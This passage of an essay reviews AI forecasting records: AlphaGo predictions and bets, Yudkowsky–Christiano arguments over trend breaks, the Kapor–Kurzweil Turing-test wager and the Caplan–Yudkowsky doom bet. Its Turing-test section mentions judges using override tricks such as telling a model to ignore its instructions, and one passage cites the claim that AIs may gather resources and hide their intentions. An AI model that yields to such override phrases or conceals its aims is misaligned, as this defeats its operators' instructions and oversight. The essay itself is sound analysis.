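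Another user, WJK, asked why DeepMind would announce a match for March, with a $1 million prize, if it had only a 5% chance and could have waited until April or May. Jean-Pierre answered that he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. WJK had the better argument, and it required no knowledge of Go. DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October, so outsiders could infer something from its choice of date. Kim's point about self-play turned out to be wrong as well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself and became the strongest version yet.

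A second superforecaster on the site gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, knowing that most forecasts were going the other way. WJK asked whether this forecaster would bet against AlphaGo at odds that were favorable if its chance was below 40%. The forecaster agreed that the bet was an obvious one to take but declined it, adding that Good Judgment Open was technically a game and that the 8% was chosen partly with the game in mind. Rewarding people for beating the crowd gives them a reason to post more extreme forecasts than they believe, so the 8% may overstate this person's doubts.

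Go players doubted AlphaGo too. In a Go forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), about 71% of the 113 voters chose Lee, 20% chose AlphaGo and 9% thought it too close to call. A poster called pookpooi extrapolated from the program's recent gains and guessed that it would win 5–0 if it kept improving at the same rate and 3–2 if it stalled. An experienced amateur replied on 30 January that extrapolation was fun but not much more. The extrapolation turned out to be a very good forecast, as AlphaGo won 4–1, between the two guesses.

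| Forecast | When | For AlphaGo or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: an AI beats any professional in 2016 | Before 27 January | Roughly 20–30% |
| Metaculus: same question | 1 March | 90% |
| Metaculus: AlphaGo beats Lee | Before the match | 64% |
| Good Judgment Open: AlphaGo beats Lee | 8 March | 65% |
| Two superforecasters on Good Judgment Open | Before the match | 5% and 8% |
| Go forum poll | From late January | 20% of votes |

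The last row is a vote count, not a probability. Someone who thought AlphaGo had a 45% chance would still have voted for Lee.

### The week of the match

One LessWrong user announced in an open thread that the match was under way and that they were betting on Lee. They lost that bet, but the other bettor then bet them that Lee would not win a single game. Lee won Game 4, so the user broke even.

After the first game, another user proposed two explanations for a result that had looked close. AlphaGo might be maximising its chance of winning regardless of the margin, and so would keep winning narrowly, or the two players might be evenly matched, and each would win some games. The user later added that evidence was accumulating for the first explanation, and after the match that the truth seemed to be somewhere between the two. The user labelled both additions as edits, so the original guess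 is still visible.

After Lee lost the first two games, a commenter calculated his chance of winning the match. If the players were equal, Lee would win the remaining three games 12.5% of the time. If every probability of Lee winning a game, from 0 to 1, was equally plausible beforehand, the two losses reduced his chance of winning the match to 5%. The commenter thought most people had expected a close match, which fits the 64% and 65% better than the 5% and 8%.

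The same starting assumption gives Lee an even chance of winning at least one of the three remaining games. The community prediction on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* was 25%, or about 9% a game if the games were independent. Lee won Game 4, and the community's baseline score was −109.3. Forecasters had updated too slowly in December, and by the middle of the match they seem to have updated too far. They later became even more confident in AlphaGo. Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), opened on 8 January, shows a community prediction of 1%, and no human beat it that year.

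Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook post after Game 2 and published it while AlphaGo was winning Game 3. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reprinted it on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He argued that Lee was probably far outclassed. Professionals had thought Lee was ahead at times, but AlphaGo did not try to build a visible lead in territory, so the board could look even while Lee's chances shrank. He also laughed at professionals who thought they had spotted mistakes. He wrote that if a person prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, the sensible conclusion is that the person misjudged one of them.

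Then AlphaGo played badly and lost Game 4. Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the post saying that the loss "at least partially invalidated" it. The loss had surprised him and others, and he now suspected that machines could be partly superhuman, yet have flaws that a person can find and exploit, over a wider range than he had thought. At the end of the post he called AlphaGo probably "superhuman with bugs" and admitted that MIRI had not thought much about that case. He left the mistaken passages in, which makes the post a much better record than a corrected version would have been.

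One earlier prediction in the post did come true. While the first game was still undecided, Yudkowsky had tweeted that he would be most surprised if either side won only three games, rather than four or five. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, so he thought its program was unlikely to have improved by just enough to make the match even. AlphaGo won 4–1, but the tweet didn't predict which side would win or give a probability. Many people could have agreed with it, including Jean-Pierre, who expected Lee to win every game.

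Yudkowsky also brought up the 2008 debate in the post. He thought that AlphaGo fitted his side of it, not Hanson's picture of an economy in which companies buy and sell parts of AI systems. DeepMind had published its method, but it had built AlphaGo without help from the companies that sold Go programs. Yudkowsky didn't say in this part of the post whether he had expected AlphaGo to win.

### The bet that Yudkowsky lost

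On 17 January 2017 he commented on Caplan's blog post announcing their bet on the end of the world. He wrote that he had made two multi-thousand-dollar bets in 2016 and lost both, one against AlphaGo winning the match with Lee and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. He added that he had been "betting with the GJP superforecasters in both cases".

This comment, written ten months after the match, is the earliest public mention of the bet among these records. It is a later account, but a credible one, because people seldom invent an embarrassing loss of that size. He did not give the odds, the date or the other bettor's name. If the odds were even, the bet would show that he thought AlphaGo had less than a 50% chance. If he risked $1,000 to win $4,000, it would show only that he thought Lee had at least a 20% chance, which nearly everybody believed.

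Yudkowsky explained his lost bet in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017). AlphaGo Zero had started with no human games to learn from and reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had guessed in an interview during the Lee match that learning from scratch might take a few months. Yudkowsky considered the result evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, because DeepMind had built a better player without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. He also wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains, "because reality held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson.

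The explanation is logically sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yudkowsky's view of AI implied a 30% chance of AlphaGo beating Lee and Hanson's view implied 10%. Both men would bet on Lee and lose, but AlphaGo's win would be three times as likely on Yudkowsky's view and should move an observer towards him. The explanation works only if Hanson's view implied a lower probability than Yudkowsky's, and neither man had published one. By the same arithmetic, the win would favour the Good Judgment crowd, which gave AlphaGo a 65% chance, over both of them.

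Yudkowsky also introduced his summary of Hanson's position with "As I recall and as I understood", so the comparison rests partly on memory. Hanson replied that the best evidence on whether powerful, broad systems need a lot of complexity is how complex such systems are, and that one capable system that mainly uses one simple tool tells us little. A LessWrong reader found the reply very defensive. Hanson had a reasonable point that Go has fixed rules and lets a program generate as much practice as it needs. Yudkowsky admitted this, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn the game.

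AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the importance Hanson gave to accumulated human knowledge, at least in a game with perfect feedback. It is weaker evidence about whether a single project can take over the world, because being far ahead at Go gives a company very little power over anyone else.

### Were the superforecasters at 20%?

In 2021 Yudkowsky gave another account of his bet. He said that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, that he had not disagreed at the time, and that he had bet with them and updated afterwards. He used this to argue that good forecasters can miss a jump in AI.

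A LessWrong commenter found the 65% on Good Judgment Open and the 64% on Metaculus and flagged the claim as false. The commenter wrote that if forecasters had got AlphaGo right and Yudkowsky had got it wrong, people should trust forecasters slightly more and Yudkowsky slightly less. Others suggested that he might be remembering the 20% from before the Fan Hui news, but he had dated the number to February 2016, after that news.

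Yudkowsky answered that his memory was not great in general, but that he had bet his own money and advised others to do the same, and would be surprised to have got it so wrong. He also pointed out that anyone can post on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, and said he was remembering what superforecasters had said. As an example he linked to a comment in the Good Judgment Open thread that contains Jean-Pierre's 10% and 5%, but warned that his memory of having read the comment might be false. The commenter thanked him for clarifying, and added that many Metaculus users had chosen 20% on the match, although more than 80% of Metaculus users had gone higher.

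The public crowds were not at 20%, so reading "superforecasters" as "forecasting sites" gives a false picture. At least two superforecasters were well below 20%, but the records don't show what superforecasters thought as a group, because two people who posted their reasons are a poor sample and the site's crowd figure mixes superforecasters with everyone else. The January 2017 comment supports Yudkowsky a little, since it shows that he believed he had been on the superforecasters' side well before anyone challenged him, though he could still have been wrong about it in 2017.

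Participants in the 2021 thread, including people who had followed the match closely, remembered opinion shifting at different times, which is a good reason to check the records. One recalled some people updating after the Fan Hui match and everybody else after the Lee match. In the forecast history, most of the change comes before the Lee match, at least among Metaculus users.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

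Christiano and Yudkowsky had a larger disagreement about whether AlphaGo was a jump at all. In a September 2021 chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo contained very little innovation over earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In 2016 he had credited DeepMind with a "big architectural insight". Both statements can be true, since in 2021 he was counting everything that went into the program, down to multiplying tensors by matrices. But they support rather different explanations of what causes a jump, and the later statement suited his argument that a system can have nearly all the ingredients of a powerful AI without much of its effect.

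Christiano replied in another of the conversations, published in November 2021 (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021). He used a graph on which Go programs had gained about one "stone", the unit of handicap in Go, every year since 1980. In 2012 the best programs were at about 4 or 5 dan amateur. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger by DeepMind's figures, and one of those stones came from using more computing power to play, so the gain was roughly four stones in roughly four years. Christiano estimated that the program was then within one or two stones of the best humans, and that DeepMind could make it superhuman by adding far more computing power. He concluded that beating the best human was not a big discontinuity.

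Yudkowsky suspected that someone had looked back and found a measure that made the result seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014. That answers the charge that the measure was chosen after the match, but it doesn't show that anyone had used the graph to forecast a win in 2016. Bostrom, also writing in 2014, had relied on nearly the same rate of progress and estimated that a win was about a decade away.

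Christiano could say that Bostrom left out how much computing power a rich company would buy. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it counts as a forecast only if someone said it before 2016. Christiano said that DeepMind was only "slightly ahead of schedule" in beating the best humans, but it was several years ahead of the one dated estimate of when that would happen.

Christiano made concessions about later versions. After allowing for extra computing power, he first estimated that the strongest version was about six years ahead of schedule, or at least five. Christiano and colleagues record that he then redid the estimate using Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. DeepMind's figures put that version about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. That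 is 16 years of progress in about 5, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates ratings, which left 7 to 9. His final guess was 10 years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

By Christiano's own numbers, AlphaGo and its successors broke the trend in Go, which nearly settles this part of the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano thought the break mattered less than Yudkowsky did, because few people had put serious effort into Go before DeepMind, and one well-funded group can move quickly in a field with little investment. He expected fewer such jumps in AI as a whole as investment grew. Go ratings from 2017 can't test that expectation, because it concerns later AI.

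### Who was surprised

In the same period, Yudkowsky described the sort of person who believed Hanson in 2008 and was then "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo". Christiano found this condescending. He replied that AlphaGo was very unsurprising to him, and that it was hard to tell who had been surprised unless people stated their predictions in advance. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Christiano's lack of surprise at the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said it was important to have predicted such things publicly beforehand.

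Christiano and Yudkowsky were both right, and the rule counts against both of them. Christiano's evidence that AlphaGo did not surprise him was a trend line and his own report. Yudkowsky's record is clearer and worse, because he lost thousands of dollars. If AlphaGo surprised anyone, he is the best-documented case. Many others were in the same position, including most voters on the Go forum and the Metaculus crowd of December 2015. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) also describes the wins as unexpected. By March 2016, however, a forecaster who had read the news and looked at a public forecasting site would have considered AlphaGo the favourite.

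People close to MIRI also remember the mood there differently. One commenter, who was in the office the week AlphaGo came out, remembered people treating it as part of what they had foreseen, though they had not predicted the exact event. Another thought everyone around MIRI had seemed surprised that it happened in the 2010s rather than the 2020s or 2030s. A third quoted Yudkowsky's 2017 essay and said AlphaGo had matched some of MIRI's expectations but not the timing. The third account fits the dated texts best. In a post from the week of the match, Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo as support for his general view, and his bet shows he did not expect it so soon.

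The argument led Yudkowsky and Christiano to give probabilities for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano began below 4%, then moved to 8% after looking at old papers. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. Neither forecast was good, but Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and neither system solved the sixth problem that year.

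## Two public bets that fall due by 2030

Yudkowsky did not publish the odds of his AlphaGo bet, so we can't tell from it how confident he was. Two other bets about AI have detailed written terms, and both run until the end of 2029. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by then. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, would not end the world by then.

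### The terms that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Kapor and Kurzweil's wager was the first on Long Bets, a site where the Long Now Foundation, a charity that promotes long-term thinking, registers predictions and stakes. According to the page for *Bet 1*, $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

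Alan Turing's 1950 paper left much about the test open, so the two men needed rules of their own. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes a committee made up of Kurzweil and Kapor, each of whom can name a substitute, and a third member with a middle-ground view. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge chats for two hours with each of the three foils and with one computer, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent their life stories. A session consists of at least three trials, and the final session is due in 2029.

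At least two of the three judges must call the computer human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

The ranking is probably the harder condition. Suppose each judge calls only the last-place candidate a machine. A computer that fools just one judge has two last places and a median rank of 1. No foil can have a median that low, so the computer also fails the ranking. But a computer that every judge ranks third of the four fools all of them and still fails the ranking.

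Even a perfect imitator could lose this way. If judges can't tell the computer from the foils, it has an even chance of finishing in the top two, and a slightly better chance of passing the trial because ties count in its favour. The general rules don't fix how many trials it has to pass, and the committee's choice could matter as much as the quality of the computer. At even odds per trial, a perfect imitator would pass at least one of three trials with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and all three with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%.

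Kapor gave his reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), an essay on Kurzweil's own website, KurzweilAI. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, because both depend on remembering facts. But he thought a smart judge would catch it by asking about bodies, senses and feelings. He argued that most human knowledge of such things is tacit and has never been written down, so a computer that learned by reading scanned books would never acquire it. He also recalled the 1980s boom in "expert systems", programs meant to match human specialists, which ended when the programs turned out to handle only narrow fields.

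As Kapor summarises it, Kurzweil's plan was to scan the brain in fine detail, copy how each region processes information, and let the resulting machine read books. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called Kapor's essay a thorough statement of the classic arguments against such machines arriving within a few decades. Kapor had ended by saying that Kurzweil was smarter than any machine was going to be. Kurzweil answered that he wished it were true, and complained of how little he could read and how few people he could talk to with a "mere hundred trillion connections" in his brain. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1990 he expected machines to pass the Turing test around 2020, and that by 2005 he was saying 2029.

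The stake shows little about how sure either man was. Long Bets allows only even odds, so at most it shows that Kurzweil thought a pass more likely than not and Kapor thought it less likely than not. The money was also a weak incentive. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed in 2017 that the site's fund earns about 3% a year after fees, against 7% for the stock market. On those figures, a dollar staked for 27 years brings the winner's charity 2 × 1.03²⁷ = $4.44, while a dollar in shares would have grown to 1.07²⁷ = $6.21, so even a donor certain of winning would have raised more for charity by buying shares. Kapor and Kurzweil also staked their reputations, and their essays are better evidence of what they believed than the $20,000 stake.

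### How close the latest Turing tests come

In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that people could no longer tell the best language models from humans in five-minute chats. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a 15-minute test. In both, a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is human. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance, picking it about half the time.

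In the five-minute tests, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, well above chance, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With only a basic prompt to convince the judge that they were human, they scored 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, scored 23%, which shows that the judges were not simply guessing. In the fifteen-minute test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 59% with the same persona, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

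| | Kapor–Kurzweil rules | Jones and Bergen, 5 minutes | Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | One computer, three humans | One computer, one human | One computer, one human |
| Time | Two hours with each | Up to 5 minutes for both at once | 15 minutes for both at once |
| Judges | Three, whom the committee picks | 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who also took turns as the human | 205 paid online participants |
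| Task | Judge and rank all four | Pick the human | Pick the human |
| To pass | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three humans | Judges no better than chance | Judges no better than chance |

The tests match the bet in that everybody communicates by text, the humans try to seem human, and the machine may lie about itself. They fall short on length, the choice of judges and the number of humans the machine has to match. A judge and a candidate exchanged a median of 22 messages in fifteen minutes, and at that pace they would exchange about 176 in a two-hour interview.

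Jones and Bergen found no sign in the longer test that exchanging more messages made judges more accurate, but comparing their two studies suggests that more time may help them. Among paid online participants, LLaMa's success rate was 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the fifteen-minute test, while ELIZA's was 27% and 17%. Each drop could be due to chance, though both are in the direction Kapor would hope for. GPT-5 took only the longer test, so its 59% has no five-minute score to compare with.

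Most judges made small talk, but the most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for breaking a model out of its role, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, someone who tried the researchers' public demo described asking both candidates how many words were in the question. The machine answered eight and stood by it. The human correctly answered nine and seemed annoyed at being asked again. A judge with two hours and some practice could ask many such questions, which is the main reason to doubt that the models in these tests, now over a year old, would have won the bet for Kurzweil.

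Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, made the same objection in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, writing that a short test doesn't show that "you could fool a trained judge for hours". Jones and Bergen agree that this is an open question, and suggest tests of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and practice with feedback.

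Other results are mixed. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers in Finland registered in advance their prediction that judges would catch a language model chatting in Finnish. Across 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed. With so few games, though, the study could have failed to detect that judges were somewhat better than chance. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players each chatted with one partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

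People also disagree about whether a five-minute pass counts as passing the Turing test. A commenter in the forum thread wanted to reserve the term for a stricter test, but conceded when someone quoted Turing on an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. That concession may have been premature. As *Who are you?* points out, Turing mentioned the five minutes in a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. To pass his test, a machine had to fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman would. The dispute doesn't affect the bet, because Kapor and Kurzweil wrote their own test, which nobody has yet reported a computer passing.

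Kapor's reasoning has held up less well than his side of the bet. He thought questions about human experience would expose a machine. In Jones and Bergen's tests, questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective, probably because the models had read so much about being in love or feeling the wind. People have evidently written down more of their tacit knowledge than Kapor supposed, or at least enough for a machine to imitate it for fifteen minutes. Kurzweil was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, but so far he has been wrong that engineers would first have to copy the brain, so either man could win the bet with a largely mistaken explanation.

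Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil, but by very different margins. In September 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) was 85%, with 524 forecasters. That November, the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, showed two markets on the same bet at 52% and 55%. Part of the gap may come from doubts about whether the organisers will hold a test in time, rather than about the computers. Another Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, counts only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation. Under the rules, Kapor wins if no computer passes such a test in time.

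In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil chatted with it, published the transcript and found it lacking. He expected a long run of dubious claims. In a statement reprinted by Integral Options (2014), he complains of "premature announcements" but still thinks that the test, with the right rules, is the right measure of human-level intelligence. He made his side of the record more credible by holding to a hard version of the test when an easier one would have favoured him.

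### A hundred dollars now or two hundred in 2030

The other bet is smaller. Caplan announced on his blog that he had paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of 2017. Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The person who doubts the catastrophe pays first, as with the $10 that the commenter Unknown offered Yudkowsky in 2008.

Yudkowsky drafted the terms, which cover only human extinction, a much narrower outcome than the catastrophes pessimists worry about. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would lose $200 even if an AI killed nearly everyone, or took over and left people alive. One reader, Mark Bahner, pointed out that even a nuclear war started by a machine would not count. Caplan also wins if somebody in full control of an AI deliberately uses it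 to destroy the world.

The terms give a break-even probability. Call the chance of extinction by unaligned AI before 2030 p, and let r be the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. The repayment is worth 200 × (1 − p) on average, and it arrives after 13 years, so its value in 2017 is 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³. This equals the $100 that Caplan paid when

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2.

Someone who thinks the chance is lower than p should prefer Caplan's side, and someone who thinks it is higher should prefer Yudkowsky's. The table also shows the result for repayment after four years, which is useful for a more recent bet of Caplan's.

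| Real interest rate | Break-even chance, 13 years | Break-even chance, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0 | 38% |

The bet isn't safe evidence that Yudkowsky put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 35%, although its terms seem to imply this at a 2% rate. That would be an extraordinary forecast for 2017.

The formula assumes that whoever holds the $100 gets the full benefit of it before any catastrophe. If Yudkowsky instead saves it at a real return of 2%, he has $129 in 2030, in 2017 dollars, and owes $200. He loses $71 if the world survives and gains nothing if it doesn't. He benefits from the bet only if he spends the money, but he could also borrow money to spend from a bank, and he wouldn't have to repay that after extinction either. A bank loan at any real rate below 5.5% would leave him better off than the bet, however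 likely he thinks the end of the world is. The economist Scott Sumner compared the bet to a loan in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended, and wrote that without the public debate "it's really just a loan".

The same goes for Caplan. If he would otherwise have left the $100 in savings until 2030, the end of the world would wipe out the savings too, so the bet beats saving at any p as long as real interest rates stay under 5.5%. He called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". The bet shows less about his beliefs than his comment that rates that high were unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

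Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the largest uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle. Someone called Sam raised the risk that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, and suspected it was connected to Yudkowsky's belief in AI doom. Over 13 years at 2% interest, a 10% chance of non-payment would cut the break-even probability of doom from 35% to 28%, since Caplan could then expect only 90% of the $200 even if the world survived.

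Yudkowsky's bet is weak evidence of what he expected, because he hoped to lose it. In the comment that records his lost bets of 2016, he noted that Caplan had won all of his own. He had then asked Caplan for this bet, hoping to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own talent for losing. He warned readers that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". The terms required Caplan to say that Yudkowsky would prefer the world not to be destroyed. Several readers took the bet half seriously, as very cheap insurance.

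When he joked about what benefit he might get from Caplan's luck, his gut feeling was that the world not ending before 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask". This suggests he was worried about the 2020s, but it fits a 10% chance of the world ending by then as well as a 60% chance.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with a new taker but the same date and terms. He paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by then. Doubling money in under four years takes a real return of about 19% a year or more, far above an ordinary mortgage rate. Colburn could therefore borrow more cheaply elsewhere unless his credit is poor, which makes his choice harder to explain as a loan on good terms. The interest rate also hardly matters for this bet, because the break-even chance in the table stays between 38% and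 50%. The new bet comes closer to showing what its taker believes, although a few hundred dollars is not much to pay for making a point in public.

Caplan also wrote that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, and that doomers should therefore find his defeat "even more foreseeable" now. He still scoffs at the idea of extinction. He had badly underestimated AI progress in another bet. After the original ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, he bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six of them by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A a few months later, to what he called his "surprise and no small dismay". That misjgment doesn't mean he is wrong to expect people to be around in 2030.

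### What Caplan and Yudkowsky wrote without a stake

The two men had argued on the same blog ten months before their bet, and that exchange shows much more about what they thought than the bet does. On 29 March 2016, two weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky listed four claims and asked Caplan which he denied. The first was that an AI can be intelligent and have almost any goal, so it won't automatically be nice. The second was that, whatever its goal, it will have reasons to gather resources and hide its intentions. The third was that AIs could gain capability very rapidly or get far ahead, in scenarios he called "more plausible than not". The fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

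Caplan accepted more of this than his later scoffing suggests. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and agreed outright with the second claim. He also found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately build them that way, and this scared him no more than bad governments already did. He rejected the third claim "at least in spirit" and sided with Robin Hanson on foom. He objected that anything is possible, and wished Yudkowsky had given "an unconditional probability with a time frame". People were still arguing over the same ambiguity in 2026.

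Yudkowsky replied the next day that Caplan was right and that only probabilities matter, but he didn't give one. He said that timelines were the hardest part of AGI to forecast and that nobody had good knowledge of them. If forced to infer his beliefs from his actions, he said, he seemed to be planning for "between 8 and 40 years". He gave that range partly because he could do little in less than eight years and would have to replan by 40 anyway.

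Counted from March 2016, that range runs from March 2024 to March 2056. Late 2026 is about two and a half years into it, and since he gave neither a probability nor a best guess, no outcome in the next thirty years can prove him wrong either. The range does help in assessing the 2017 bet. If Yudkowsky had spread AGI's arrival evenly over those 32 years, which he never claimed to do, about 18% of the probability would have fallen before 2030. The probability of extinction by then would have been lower still, since AGI has to arrive first, and so well below the 35% that would justify his side of the bet at 2% interest. This supports his own account that the bet began as a joke about luck.

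He also wrote in that comment that he would be "pretty shocked" if an AGI passed a "real no-holds-barred Turing Test", covering all human capabilities that a one-hour conversation can test, and life as we know it was still continuing two years later. Jones and Bergen's tests fall far short of this. The longest lasted fifteen minutes, with ordinary people as judges, and skilled questioning might have exposed the models in less than an hour. The two years have therefore not begun. Even if they were counted from the five-minute result of March 2025, they would run until March 2027.

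In October 2025, the median forecast on a Metaculus (2022) question was that a machine would pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in May 2029. If one passes then, the two years would end in 2031, after the bet with Caplan comes due.

Yudkowsky went further in the next sentence and said he would be pretty shocked if AI got to that point at all before the end of the world, because an AGI has to be "strictly superhuman to pass as human". The short tests give some reason to doubt his argument. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. They also did best when playing someone with ordinary limitations. But Yudkowsky's claim was about a judge who can examine every human skill for an hour, which leaves much less room for bluffing.

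A day earlier he had sounded less certain. He wrote in his original challenge that if AGI did not destroy everything, he would have needed to learn some new fact, but "it wouldn't be extremely surprising". "Pretty shocked" has the opposite emphasis. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers every way AGI might turn out well, including somebody solving the problem in time, and the later one covers a particular sequence of events. Still, quoting only one of them can make Yudkowsky's view in March 2016 look either sure of doom or fairly open about it.

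Caplan's one testable remark was that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son reached driving age in ten years' time, which put the deadline at about March 2026. By then Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling rides in cars with no one at the wheel in several American cities. If that counts as having self-driving cars, Caplan was too pessimistic. If he meant a car that a family could buy and send anywhere with a teenager inside, his doubt was justified. He gave neither a definition nor a probability, which is what he had criticised Yudkowsky for, and saying he would be grateful for the cars didn't commit him to much of a prediction.

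Someone had predicted on Long Bets that no fully autonomous car would be on the market for the general public by 2025. In early 2017 Gwern gave that prediction a tentative 20%, which implies an 80% chance of such a car within eight years. This forecast is bolder than Caplan's doubt and easier to score, once someone decides whether a robotaxi ride counts as a car on the market. If it does, Gwern's forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, and if it doesn't, 0.64.

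## Metaculus questions on AI, 2015–2020

Gwern's forecast about self-driving cars is hard to score because nobody said beforehand whether a robotaxi ride would count. Metaculus requires question writers to state in advance what would make the answer yes. Its users began forecasting self-driving cars within months of the site's first questions. In December 2015 somebody asked whether a fully autonomous car would be on the market by 2018, and in March 2016 somebody asked whether a driverless fleet would be carrying passengers by the end of 2018. Metaculus resolved both questions as no, the first on 9 January 2018 and the second on 2 January 2019.

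Between October 2015 and early April 2016, Metaculus opened at least six questions on whether an AI would do a particular task by a particular date. Two were about cars, two were about Go, one was about a program that could summarise a short video, and one was about a program that could pass for a human over twenty questions. Only the Go questions resolved as yes. Forecasters were, if anything, too hopeful about the video program, although someone looking only at the Go questions would conclude that they underestimated AI. The community prediction for the video question stood at 42% at the end of January 2016, and Metaculus ruled that no such system had appeared by the July deadline.

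The forecast history of the video question starts at 69% on 2 November 2015 and drops to 44.5% in the next entry, twelve days later. The 69% probably came from one or two people, so the first number in a history may be little more than a guess. Later numbers combine forecasts from more people. Metaculus describes the community prediction as a time-weighted median, in which newer forecasts count for more. It also calculates a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%.

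You can't tell from either number who the forecasters were, and a pessimist and an optimist may well enter the same date for AGI. Forecasters can give their reasons in the comments under a question, but most don't. One question from 2016 had 72 forecasters and 5 comments.

### Human–machine parity before 2040

The most ambitious of the early AI questions, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), opened on 1 December 2016. It describes a two-hour exam in which three expert interviewers ask the same series of questions of a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science, all from leading research universities. The interviewers try to choose questions that favour the humans, and a disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult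 another person. The question resolves as yes if the machine outscores at least two of the three students on such a test before 2040.

The format resembles the Kapor–Kurzweil test, but the machine doesn't have to pass as human. It doesn't matter if a skilled judge recognizes it because it types instantly or knows far more than a person would, as long as its answers are better.

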